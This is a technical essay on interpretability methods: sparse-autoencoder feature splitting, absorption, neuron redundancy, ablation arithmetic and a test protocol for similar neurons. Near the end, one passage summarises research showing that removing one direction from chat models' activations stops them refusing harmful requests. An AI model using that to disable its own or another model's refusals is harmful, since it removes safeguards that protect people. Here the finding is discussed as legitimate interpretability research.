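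The network has two features in every row of the table, but the criterion chooses three latents in the last row because it calculates description length as if latents were independent. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases (neither feature, A only, B only, both), so the dictionary whose latents are closer to independent has the shorter description. This is a reasonable way to choose a dictionary that people can read one latent at a time, which is what Ayonrinde and colleagues want. But how often two features occur together in text doesn't determine how many features the network has.

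They tried the criterion on SAEs trained directly on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and less sparse ones had latents for small fragments. This supports the view that maximising sparsity goes too far, although the test didn't use a network's features.

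### A two-way distinction with ten or more latents

Splitting in language models is hard to judge because nobody has a list of the network's features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, partly avoided this problem by choosing a task whose mechanism other researchers had already studied. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer is the name that occurs only once. Among other things, the model represents whether that name came first or second.

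Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on an attention head that copies the answer. Position has only two values in this task, but the SAEs regularly used ten or more latents to encode it. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same position. The sets hardly overlapped, and the sentences in each had nothing else obvious in common. SAEs trained from different random starts or on different sentences found latents that were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting to one training run can't fully explain the split.

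Makelov and colleagues also built dictionaries from labelled sentences, with features that corresponded to position and to the two names. These dictionaries gave good control over the model's answers, which suggests that the model treats position as a two-way distinction. Makelov and colleagues caution that the SAE hasn't necessarily failed, since the best sparse description of the activations might not include position as a single unit. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether the latents in this split have different roles.

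Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose structure they knew. The data formed two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, and each point was equally likely to come from either cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower training loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary with two latents, even though one latent per cloud would seem ideal. According to Shi and colleagues, this held for every penalty weight up to about 7 in the reported comparison. It also holds with unlimited data, because the construction of the random latents doesn't depend on the sample.

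A likely reason is that a dictionary with two latents can't describe where a point lies within its cloud, while one with 1,000 latents can reconstruct some of the variation within each cloud. Real activations also vary in many ways within any category a person would name, so the same thing could happen with them, though we can't tell from the example how often it does.

### When the count levels off

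If most extra latents came from an SAE dividing features ever more finely, the number of features found should keep growing with the dictionary. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three tasks with a limited number of meaningful features. Each task was to decide whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They then trained SAEs on the hidden layer, with dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times the layer's size.

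Their count of features is not the number of latents. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four latents with equal shares of the total activation count as 4 effective features. If one latent has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the four count as about 2.6. Latents that are rarely active therefore add little.

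With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, the number kept growing across all the sizes tested, and Bereska and colleagues attribute this growth to feature splitting. With a weight of 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

But the count can settle at a number different from the number of features in the network. In the A-and-B example, the number of useful latents also levels off, but at three rather than two. Bereska and colleagues accept that the absolute count depends on the SAE's design and recommend using it mainly to compare networks analysed in the same way. The two clouds of points may behave differently from the parity task because their activations vary continuously, which always leaves some variation for further latents to reconstruct, as can happen with an angle.

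### Absorption and hedging

A larger dictionary can also keep a broad latent but leave gaps in what it fires on. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent fired on that name instead. Researchers call this absorption. The broad latent's strongest examples still look correct, so someone who inspected only those would not notice the gap.

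Hedging is the opposite error, in which a dictionary with too few latents may merge several features that tend to occur together into one latent. For example, suppose an SAE has only one latent for both "French" and "parliamentary debate", and the training text contains many French debates. A latent whose direction lies between the two features can reconstruct more of the activations than a latent for French alone. The table compares the outcomes for a network that represents both "punctuation" and "comma".

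| Outcome | Latents in the dictionary | Active on a comma |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | "punctuation", "comma" | Both |
| Splitting | "comma", "full stop", "question mark" | "comma" only |
| Absorption | "punctuation except commas", "comma" | "comma" only |
| Hedging | One latent that mixes "punctuation" with a correlated feature | The mixed latent |

Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Suppose 10 per cent of words begin with S, and a tenth of those are the word "short", for which the network has an additional feature. With one latent for each feature, "short" activates two latents and every other S-word activates one, for an average of 0.11 active latents per word. If the latent for "short" also supplies the S direction, the S latent can stay inactive on that word. The average then falls to 0.10, and the reconstruction is exactly as good. Shi and colleagues give a general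 version of this argument in which the two feature directions are at right angles, so absorption doesn't require superposition.

David Chanin and co-authors found feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent was a fairly good detector of words beginning with S (F1 = 0.81), but it did not fire on "short", while a latent specific to that word did. The researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and set the "short" latent to zero. The logit of the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent. In this case, a latent that looked specific to one word also carried the broader feature. Estimates of how common absorption is are less certain, because they depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand and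 mostly concern the first letters of words.

Changing the size of the dictionary tends to trade one problem for the other, because absorption increases in larger and sparser dictionaries while hedging increases in smaller ones. If a large dictionary has two latents where a smaller one has a single merged latent, the split corrects an error only if the network keeps the two features separate. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may merge correlated features itself.

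### Are latents basic units?

In 2025, Patrick Leask and co-authors tested whether an SAE's latents are the smallest meaningful parts of the network's representation. They used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latents' directions instead of on the network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and was trained on the directions of 49,152 latents from a dictionary for GPT-2. Shi and colleagues report that combinations of about four meta-latents explained 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions. If those directions had been unrelated to each other, so few meta-latents could have explained only a small part of the variance. Many of the latents therefore share components, as "comma" and "full stop" would if both contained "punctuation".

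But this decomposition is incomplete, because 45 per cent of the variance remains unexplained. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity penalty, so its latents may be no more basic than the ones it decomposes. The experiment compared only the latents' directions and didn't test when the components are active or whether the network uses them.

Leask and co-authors also compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same activations. According to Bussmann and colleagues, when the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented something new. These contained some information that the smaller dictionary lacked, since adding all of them to it reduced its reconstruction error by about 10 per cent. The other latents represented much the same things as the smaller dictionary's latents, but more sparsely, so a larger dictionary both adds features and divides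 existing ones differently.

Matryoshka SAEs show how much these boundaries depend on the training objective. In the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss added up the errors at these four sizes and for the full dictionary. Because the first group has to reconstruct "short" without the later groups, a specific latent in a later group can't replace a broad latent in the first group on that word.

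The researchers compared these SAEs with ordinary ones of a type called BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents. With about 40 latents active per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50 per cent longer to train. Their latents were less similar to one another, which suggests that the latents shared fewer components.

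Both SAEs analysed the same layer of the same model, but one used three latents per letter and the other used one, so we can't infer how many features the model has for a letter from the number of latents alone. The Matryoshka SAE's count isn't necessarily correct either. Its designers decided in advance that some latents should be broad and others specific, so finding that hierarchy in the dictionary is not evidence that the model uses one.

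### Training the dictionary again

If latents were basic units of a network, an SAE retrained from a different random start should find the same ones. Researchers usually count two latents from separate runs as a match if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7. Leask and co-authors found matches for 94 per cent of the 3,072 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, also in 2025, found matches for only about 30 per cent of latents in Llama-3-8B.

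Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared repeated runs for ten models using TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of latents to be active for each token. Depending on the model, between 44 and 68 per cent of all latents had a match in another run. Slightly under half of the latents in their GPT-2 dictionary had a match, compared with 94 per cent for Leask and co-authors. Both dictionaries had 3,072 latents, so the difference must come from something other than size, such as the layer, the training text or the training objective.

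In seven of the ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the latents most important to the model recurred less reliably across runs than the rest. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's loss increased when they set that latent to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

They traced this to one very large component of the activations. In the middle layers of these models, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along a single direction, mostly because a few coordinates take extreme values on certain tokens. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, as long as the other parts cancel. TopK limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations,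 so it does not favour the single latent. Each run produced a different set, and between 38 and 106 latents in each dictionary jointly reconstructed the direction. Setting one of them to zero did a lot of damage because the other parts no longer cancelled.

This seems to me the clearest case of latents that don't correspond to separate features, because the researchers identified both the single direction in the network and the reason that the SAE divides it. Two changes to the training confirmed their explanation:

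- They removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from between 4 and 39.5 per cent to between 73 and 99.5 per cent.
- They added a penalty on total activation, which makes latents that partly cancel each other more expensive. In GPT-2, this raised the share from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1 per cent.

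Despite the second result, a penalty on total activation doesn't prevent splitting in general. It discourages latents that cancel each other, but in the A-and-B example it still favours a latent for the combination. Removing the dominant direction left the overall match rate between 44 and 68 per cent, so a large share of the less important latents still changed from run to run.

Some of these unmatched latents may describe the same information in different ways. Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and co-authors (2026) found that unstable latents are concentrated in groups of dimensions that recur across runs. For example, two runs might both find a plane that carries some information but choose different pairs of directions within it. Gerasimov and co-authors also found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next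 token, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of the text's form. This is evidence against treating every latent as a basic unit, but it doesn't imply that all latents are arbitrary. Even a latent that recurs across runs could combine several features, because the incentive to combine them is the same in every run.

### Splits that the network uses

Some splits probably reflect distinctions that matter to the network. Ayonrinde and colleagues object only to splits that add no explanatory power, and consider a split desirable if it introduces a new conceptual distinction. Commas are a plausible example, since a comma separates digits in "1,000" but list items in "apples, pears". A language model has to treat the two differently because three digits usually follow the first and a word usually follows the second. If a larger dictionary replaces one comma latent with separate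 latents for numbers and lists, the new latents may capture a difference that the smaller dictionary missed.

Showing that the two latents fire in different contexts isn't enough to establish this, because the position latents in GPT-2 Small also fire on different sentences. It would be stronger evidence if the latents had different effects on later layers. In the comma example, one could take a sentence where the list latent is active, set that latent to zero and activate the number latent equally strongly. If the model then gives digits a much higher probability, later layers distinguish between the two latents. If its predictions hardly change, the distinction may exist only in the SAE, although the model could also have recognised the list from information elsewhere in the residual stream.

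Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer a way to measure such effects for many latents. They use the weights alone to calculate which tokens a latent promotes and how it affects the next attention layer, then set the latent to zero and check whether the model's output changes as predicted. For latents that promote a coherent set of tokens, they compared this with removing another latent of the same size that was active at the same position. Across layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the original latent had the larger effect on its most strongly associated token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The median change in that token's logit was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent.

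Liu and Deng didn't compare latents that had split from the same broader latent, but their method could be used to do so. If one comma latent promoted digits and another promoted words, that would be good evidence of a real distinction between them. Comparing promoted tokens would still leave many cases undecided, because by Liu and Deng's thresholds only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma-2 models promote a coherent set of tokens. Other latents might differ mainly in how they direct attention, which requires a separate comparison.

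## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A researcher who finds two neurons that respond to French text can compare their activations and weights, fit probes to the activations, and ablate the neurons. The table shows what each explanation predicts for two neurons in the same layer.

| Explanation | Correlation of activations | Weights | What the other neuron adds to a probe | Where ablating one neuron hurts | Ablating one neuron or both |
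|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Near 1 on all text | Same input weights and bias; any output weights | Nothing | Same inputs for either neuron | Little or no loss from one, large loss from both |
| Averaging | High, but below 1 | Partly shared input weights; similar output weights | Fewer errors of every kind | All French text, especially where the remaining neuron errs | Small loss from one, large loss from both |
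| Graded encoding | High if their ranges overlap | Similar input weights with different biases, or different preferred values | Little about presence, sometimes more about the amount | One range of strengths or values | One can hurt more than both |
| Splitting | Low or negative within French text | Different input weights, apart from any shared "French" part | More of the true cases | One kind of French text | Single losses add up to the joint loss |
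| Superposition | Low overall, though both fire on French | Little in common apart from the shared feature | Fewer false alarms | French text and unrelated text | Small loss from one, large loss from both |

It helps to compute the correlation over varied text and again over French text alone. Copies have a correlation near 1 in both cases. If instead one neuron fires on nouns, which make up 20 per cent of French tokens, and the other on verbs, which make up 15 per cent, they never fire on the same token, so their correlation within French text is about −0.2.

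Comparing two neurons' weights can settle which explanation is correct only if the neurons are copies. Probes can miss graded encoding, because if the neuron with the lower threshold already determines how much of the feature is present, adding the neuron with the higher threshold doesn't improve a probe for that amount. Testing whether the network needs both neurons requires ablation.

### Ablation arithmetic for two neurons

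Suppose a later layer should output 1 whenever the text is French, and the loss is the squared error. With both neurons intact, the loss is 0. The table gives the average loss on French text for four ways the later layer might use the two neurons, when ablated neurons are fixed at zero.

| Arrangement | Output of the later layer | Without neuron A | Without neuron B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
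| Backup | The larger activation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared signal | Half of A plus half of B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Split by input | A on half the French inputs, B on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both required | 1 only if A and B both fire | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The joint loss is the same in every row, so ablating both neurons doesn't show how the network uses them. The single losses are more informative, but they depend on how the later layer combines the neurons as well as on what the neurons encode. Two copies give the results in the top row if the later layer takes the larger activation, and those in the next row if it adds the activations. Averaging and superposition also give a shared signal when the later layer adds the neurons, so ablation on French text can't distinguish between copies, averaging and superposition. To identify superposition, a researcher has to look for damage on unrelated text.

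Several other arrangements are hard to distinguish:

- If the later layer adds the activations but caps the sum at 1, removing one neuron costs nothing. The results are the same as for a backup, although the layer always uses both neurons.
- With the absolute error instead of the squared error, a shared signal gives losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, exactly like a split. Losses on individual inputs still distinguish them. Without A, a shared signal loses 0.5 on every French input, while a split loses 1 on half of them and nothing on the rest.
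- If neuron B is in a later layer and only passes on what A encodes, removing either one breaks the chain. The losses are 1, 1 and 1, as if the two neurons were inputs to a logical AND.

With graded encoding, ablating two neurons together can do less damage than ablating either one alone, which happens in none of the four arrangements. For example, one pair of neurons computes min(x, 1) as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). If x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 3, the average squared error is 3.0 without the ReLU(x) neuron, 0.89 without the ReLU(x − 1) neuron, and 0.78 without both. Ablating both does the least damage because each neuron partly cancels the other, so this pattern is a sign of neurons with opposing effects.

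Larger groups make small effects harder to interpret. If k neurons each supply an equal share of the signal, removing one gives a loss of 1/k² and removing two gives 4/k². With ten neurons, these losses are only 0.01 and 0.04. If three neurons back each other up, removing any two has no effect, so the lack of a loss doesn't prove the pair is useless. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem by ablating every combination of their six neurons for words after "an".

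The value that replaces a neuron's activation also affects the result. Suppose a French neuron has an activation of 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, and 1 per cent of the text is French. Fixing the neuron at its average over all text, 0.01, removes nearly all of its signal on French. If it is instead fixed at its average over French text, 1, its activation on French doesn't change, so the replacement doesn't hurt performance there, however important the neuron is.

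### Does Geneformer show massive redundancy?

Geneformer is a transformer that processes lists of genes from single cells instead of text. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested joint ablation on eight groups of three SAE latents. Each group had one latent from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven groups, all three latents had labels from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov set the latents to zero in every combination, using 200 cells, and measured the effects on latents in layer 17. For each affected latent, the redundancy ratio was

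|d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where d is a standardised measure of the change. The ratio averaged 0.59 for groups from one pathway, compared with about 0.74 for pairs. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and that the redundancy deepens as more latents are ablated.

Backups should give a high ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects. If removing either of two backups changes nothing and removing both changes a lot, the sum of the single effects is close to zero and the ratio is far above 1. A shared signal or a split gives a ratio of 1 when we measure the change in activation rather than the squared error. We would expect a ratio below 1 if several latents are each required, since removing any one of them already has the full effect.

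The latents could well depend on each other in this way because they come from different layers. If the layer-0 latent activates the layer-5 latent, which activates the layer-11 latent, removing all three does no more damage than removing one, and the ratios are 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triples. The SAE can also lower the ratio. Its latents can't fall below zero, so once one ablation has reduced a layer-17 latent to zero, another can't reduce it further.

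The definition of d is a more serious problem. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) calculates d by subtracting the target latent's normal activation from its activation after the ablation in each cell, then dividing the mean of these differences by a standard deviation. The paper calls this standard deviation "pooled", but the procedure records only the mean and variance of the differences, so the divisor is apparently their standard deviation.

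If so, the values of d don't add up even when the effects do. Suppose each ablation changes the target by m on average, with a standard deviation of s across cells, so that d = m/s. If the effects of n ablations add exactly and vary independently across cells, the joint change has a mean of n·m and a standard deviation of √n·s. The joint d is then √n·m/s, and the ratio is

(√n·m/s) / (n·m/s) = 1/√n

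This is 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triples, close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. The reported ratios, including the fall from pairs to triples, are therefore about what we would expect with no redundancy. If the effects rise and fall together across cells, exact addition gives even lower ratios, down to 0.5 and 0.33.

The same definition makes synergy hard to detect. Kendiukhov counted a joint effect as synergistic only if the ratio exceeded 1, which happened in 7 of 5,000 cases. With equal and independent effects, the joint change would have to be more than 1.73 times the sum of the single changes to count, so the test could have missed some backups.

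Other details fit poorly with redundancy. The one group that combined two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, so by this measure it was slightly more redundant than the average group from a single pathway. In the main experiment of the circuit-tracing paper, about 80 per cent of the significant effects of single ablations were decreases, which Kendiukhov took as a sign that the latents mostly encode necessary rather than redundant information. The later paper attributes the pair ratio to a companion study, but the circuit-tracing paper lists joint ablation as unexplored. The pairs within the eight triples give similar ratios, however, from 0.72 to 0.78.

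*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), another study of Geneformer, also reports "distributed redundancy", but based on different evidence. It ablated attention heads, whole layers of heads, and MLPs, and found no clear change in how well the model predicts the effects of switching off genes. The parts may be redundant, or the model may not use them for this task. Showing redundancy requires finding a set of parts whose joint removal does damage that removing fewer of them doesn't.

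A better test would use latents or neurons from one layer and report changes in their original units. Researchers could then add up the individual effects and compare the sum with the joint effect.

### Why a small effect may not mean redundancy

In the French-neuron ablations, the loss on French text rose by 8 per cent in the smaller Pythia model and by 0.2 per cent in the larger one, a 40-fold difference. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons. If a French neuron's importance fell in proportion to the number of neurons, the loss in the larger model would be expected to rise by 0.19 per cent.

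Redundancy explains the numbers equally well. Suppose one neuron carried the signal in the small model and k neurons carried equal shares in the large one. With a squared-error loss, removing one neuron would then have an effect k² times smaller in the large model, so about six neurons would be enough for a 40-fold reduction. Language models don't use a squared-error loss, and the comparison involves one neuron per model, so both calculations are only rough guides. Joint ablation could distinguish the two accounts. If about six neurons share the signal, removing all six should raise the loss on French by something like 8 per cent, whereas removing six minor neurons should raise it much less.

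Gurnee and colleagues had a similar difficulty with neurons that respond to facts about people, such as their occupation or whether they are alive. Ablating individual neurons had very little effect on how the model classified people by these facts. They suggest that other neurons may carry the same information, or that earlier parts of the model may already have computed the fact, so these neurons only respond to it. In the second case, ablating the whole group might also have little effect.

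In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6, that respond to properties of the previous token, such as whether it contains a comma. Attention can also carry this information to later layers without these neurons. Gurnee and colleagues note that such potentially redundant routes complicate ablation studies.

Later parts of a network can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and co-authors found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated, and that late MLP layers tend to suppress the token the model considers most likely. Self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, so it doesn't require training that deliberately removes parts of the network.

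Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended this work in 2024 to individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They found that self-repair was usually incomplete, varied considerably between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. They identified two mechanisms for it, neither of which requires another component to encode the same feature.

The final LayerNorm can hide part of an ablated component's direct effect, because it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, and ablation changes that size. Suppose a component contributes 3 to the correct token's logit before this division and the rest of the stream contributes 2. If the component's vector has length 3 and the rest is at right angles to it with length 4, the whole stream has length 5. The logit is then (3 + 2)/5 = 1. Without the component, the stream has length 4 and the logit is 2/4 = 0.5.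 If LayerNorm had still divided by 5, the logit would have been 0.4. Ablation therefore lowers the logit by 0.5 instead of 0.6, which understates the component's direct effect by a sixth.

The other mechanism involves neurons that suppress likely tokens. Suppose these neurons remove a third of a token's lead over other tokens, so a lead of 6 becomes 4. If ablating an earlier neuron reduces the initial lead to 3, the suppression neurons remove only 1, leaving 2. The final lead falls by 2 instead of 3, although no other neuron has replaced the ablated one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the suppression neurons they found in GPT-2 help explain this form of self-repair.

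Researchers can estimate self-repair by ablating a neuron twice, once while holding all later components at their original activations and once while letting them respond. The difference between the two effects is the amount that later components offset or amplify. This estimate is imperfect too, because holding later components fixed can create combinations of activations that never occur normally. Two neurons in the same layer can't compensate for each other by changing their activations, because neither receives the other's output. If ablating neuron A changes neuron B's activation, B must be in a later layer or at a later token position.

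### Finding the neurons that a sparse probe leaves out

Joint ablation requires a list of the neurons involved, but a sparse probe leaves out redundant ones. Iterative pruning finds them by removing the selected neurons from the data, refitting the probe, and repeating until the remaining neurons no longer detect the feature.

The procedure may not have a clear end. In a layer with thousands of neurons, many will be weakly related to French, and together they may detect it well even after the obvious French neurons are gone. Gurnee and colleagues found an extreme case when they looked for neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones. Probes on a few neurons did poorly, but accuracy kept rising up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. They suspect the probe detected a pattern associated with unexpected endings, not falsehood itself.

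It therefore helps to compare each round with a control. For two-word phrases, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons from each of five sets. The individual neurons detected the phrases better than the mixtures did. If the neurons left after several rounds are no better than such mixtures, the remaining signal probably doesn't come from a few dedicated neurons.

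A related method, iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020), removes directions instead of neurons. It trains a linear probe for a label, removes the direction the probe uses from every activation vector, and trains another probe on what remains. The number of rounds needed can differ from the number of separate encodings of the label, even with two neurons.

Suppose neurons A and B are each 1 unit more active on average on French text than on other text, with independent noise of variance 1 for A and 4 for B. The best linear probe gives the less noisy neuron more weight, so it uses the direction (1, 0.25). After that direction is removed, only (0.25, −1) remains, and the averages for French and other text still differ by about 0.73 along it, so a second probe can still detect French. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead makes the averages equal, because the remaining direction,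 (1, −1), subtracts one neuron's activation from the other's and the two equal increases cancel.

Nora Belrose and co-authors proved in 2023 that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if the average activation vector is the same for every class. With two classes, removing the single direction that separates their averages is enough, even if a thousand identical neurons carry the label. The number of directions one has to erase therefore depends on the method and doesn't show how many neurons encode the feature. Removing neurons and refitting the classifier is better suited to counting them, although it identifies neurons that carry the information, whether or not the network uses them.

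### Different interventions with the same effect

Several studies have found that changing quite different parts of a network can have the same effect. There are usually possible explanations for this other than the network encoding the same thing several times.

In 2023, Yuheng Chen and co-authors described "degenerate knowledge neurons" in language models. They looked for sets of neurons that appeared to store the same fact, where the model could still answer correctly after losing some of the neurons but not after losing all of them. In biology, "degenerate" describes different structures that can perform the same function, so these neurons need not be copies of each other.

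Neurons can appear redundant in this test even if their effects add up. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and two neurons each add 3 to the correct answer's lead in logits. With both neurons, the lead is 6 and the correct answer has a probability of 99.8 per cent. With one, the lead is 3 and the probability is 95.3 per cent. With neither, the probability is 50 per cent. Removing one neuron therefore lowers the probability by only 4.5 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by about 50. But each neuron contributes half of the lead in logits, and the two might respond to different evidence for the answer. Measuring logits as well as probabilities is therefore worthwhile.

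In a more surprising case, described in a 2024 LessWrong post, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alexander Turner found more than 800 steering vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each made a small language model write code. Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to change a model's output. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started with one such vector and searched for others that would have much the same effect on a later layer.

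These vectors need not correspond to hundreds of representations of code, because perpendicular vectors can all have a component along the same direction. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but both increase the first coordinate by 1. Each of 800 perpendicular vectors of length 1 can have a component of 1/√800, or about 0.035, along one shared direction. If this direction alone controlled code-writing, each vector would have to be about 28 times as long as a vector pointing straight along it to have the same effect. A researcher could test this by removing the shared component from each vector. If the vectors still made the model write code, they would have to act in some other way. Even then, the later layers might turn many different disturbances into the same output. The vectors came from an optimisation procedure, so their existence doesn't show that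 the model produces them on ordinary text.

Refusal is a better-studied example. In 2024, Andy Arditi and co-authors reported that removing a single direction from chat models' activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and co-authors found several directions that control refusal, including cones of them. They also showed that two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because changing one can alter how much of the other appears in later layers.

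If removing any one of these directions is enough to stop refusals, they are not backups, because removing one backup should have no effect. The results resemble the row of the ablation table in which both neurons are required, or a chain in which one direction influences another. Directions inside a cone may also overlap, so removing one would also remove part of the others.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) suggests that some of the differences between directions are meaningful. It found different directions for eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, such as declining unsafe requests or requests with missing information. Steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. This looks more like several narrower features that feed into a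 common decision than several copies of one feature. All of these directions are in the residual stream, so they don't show how many neurons are involved.

### A protocol for two similar neurons

Suppose a researcher has found two neurons in one layer that both seem to detect French. The tests that take less work come first, because they can make some of the later ones unnecessary.

1. Record both activations token by token on varied text and on French text. Include difficult cases such as French names in English articles, other Romance languages, and French without accents. In a gated layer, treat positive and negative activations separately.

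2. Compare the input weights, including their lengths, and the biases. If these are the same, the neurons are copies and only their output weights can differ. If the input weights point the same way but the neurons start to fire at different levels of evidence, graded encoding is the leading explanation.

3. Examine the inputs on which the neurons disagree, including weak activations. If each neuron fires on a recognisable kind of French, this suggests splitting. If they differ in the amount of evidence they need, this suggests graded encoding. Unrelated phrases that activate only one neuron suggest superposition, and disagreements without any pattern fit averaging.

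4. Fit probes to each neuron alone and to both together, and test them on new text. Check whether adding the other neuron finds more French text, removes false alarms or improves an estimate of the amount of French. Compare any gain with what random neurons with similar firing rates add.

5. Ablate each neuron alone and then both. Measure the change in logits and in loss for each input, on French and on unrelated text, and repeat the test with later components held at their original activations. Do the same with random pairs of similar neurons to see how large an effect to expect by chance.

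6. Try to replace the pair with one neuron. Set B to zero, and add B's output weights, rescaled if B is usually more or less active than A, to those of A. This should do no damage if the neurons are copies. If they average independent errors, it should make the model slightly worse across French text. If they have split French between them, it should do damage on the kind of French that only B detects. In superposition, it should also do damage on B's unrelated features. Repeat the test with A and B exchanged.

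7. Look for other members of the group. Remove both neurons from the probe's data, fit it again, and add any strong new neurons to the list. Then ablate larger and larger sets and compare the losses with those from random sets of the same size. If ablating the original pair had no effect but ablating a larger set does, other neurons were probably compensating.

8. Check whether the neurons affect the same later components. One way is path ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution from the input of one component and leaves it in place everywhere else. Gurnee and colleagues used this in GPT-2 medium to show that a neuron in layer 4 helps to switch off a particular attention head in layer 5. If the two French neurons do different things to later components, find out whether those components use the differences between the neurons' activations, since even copies can have different effects.
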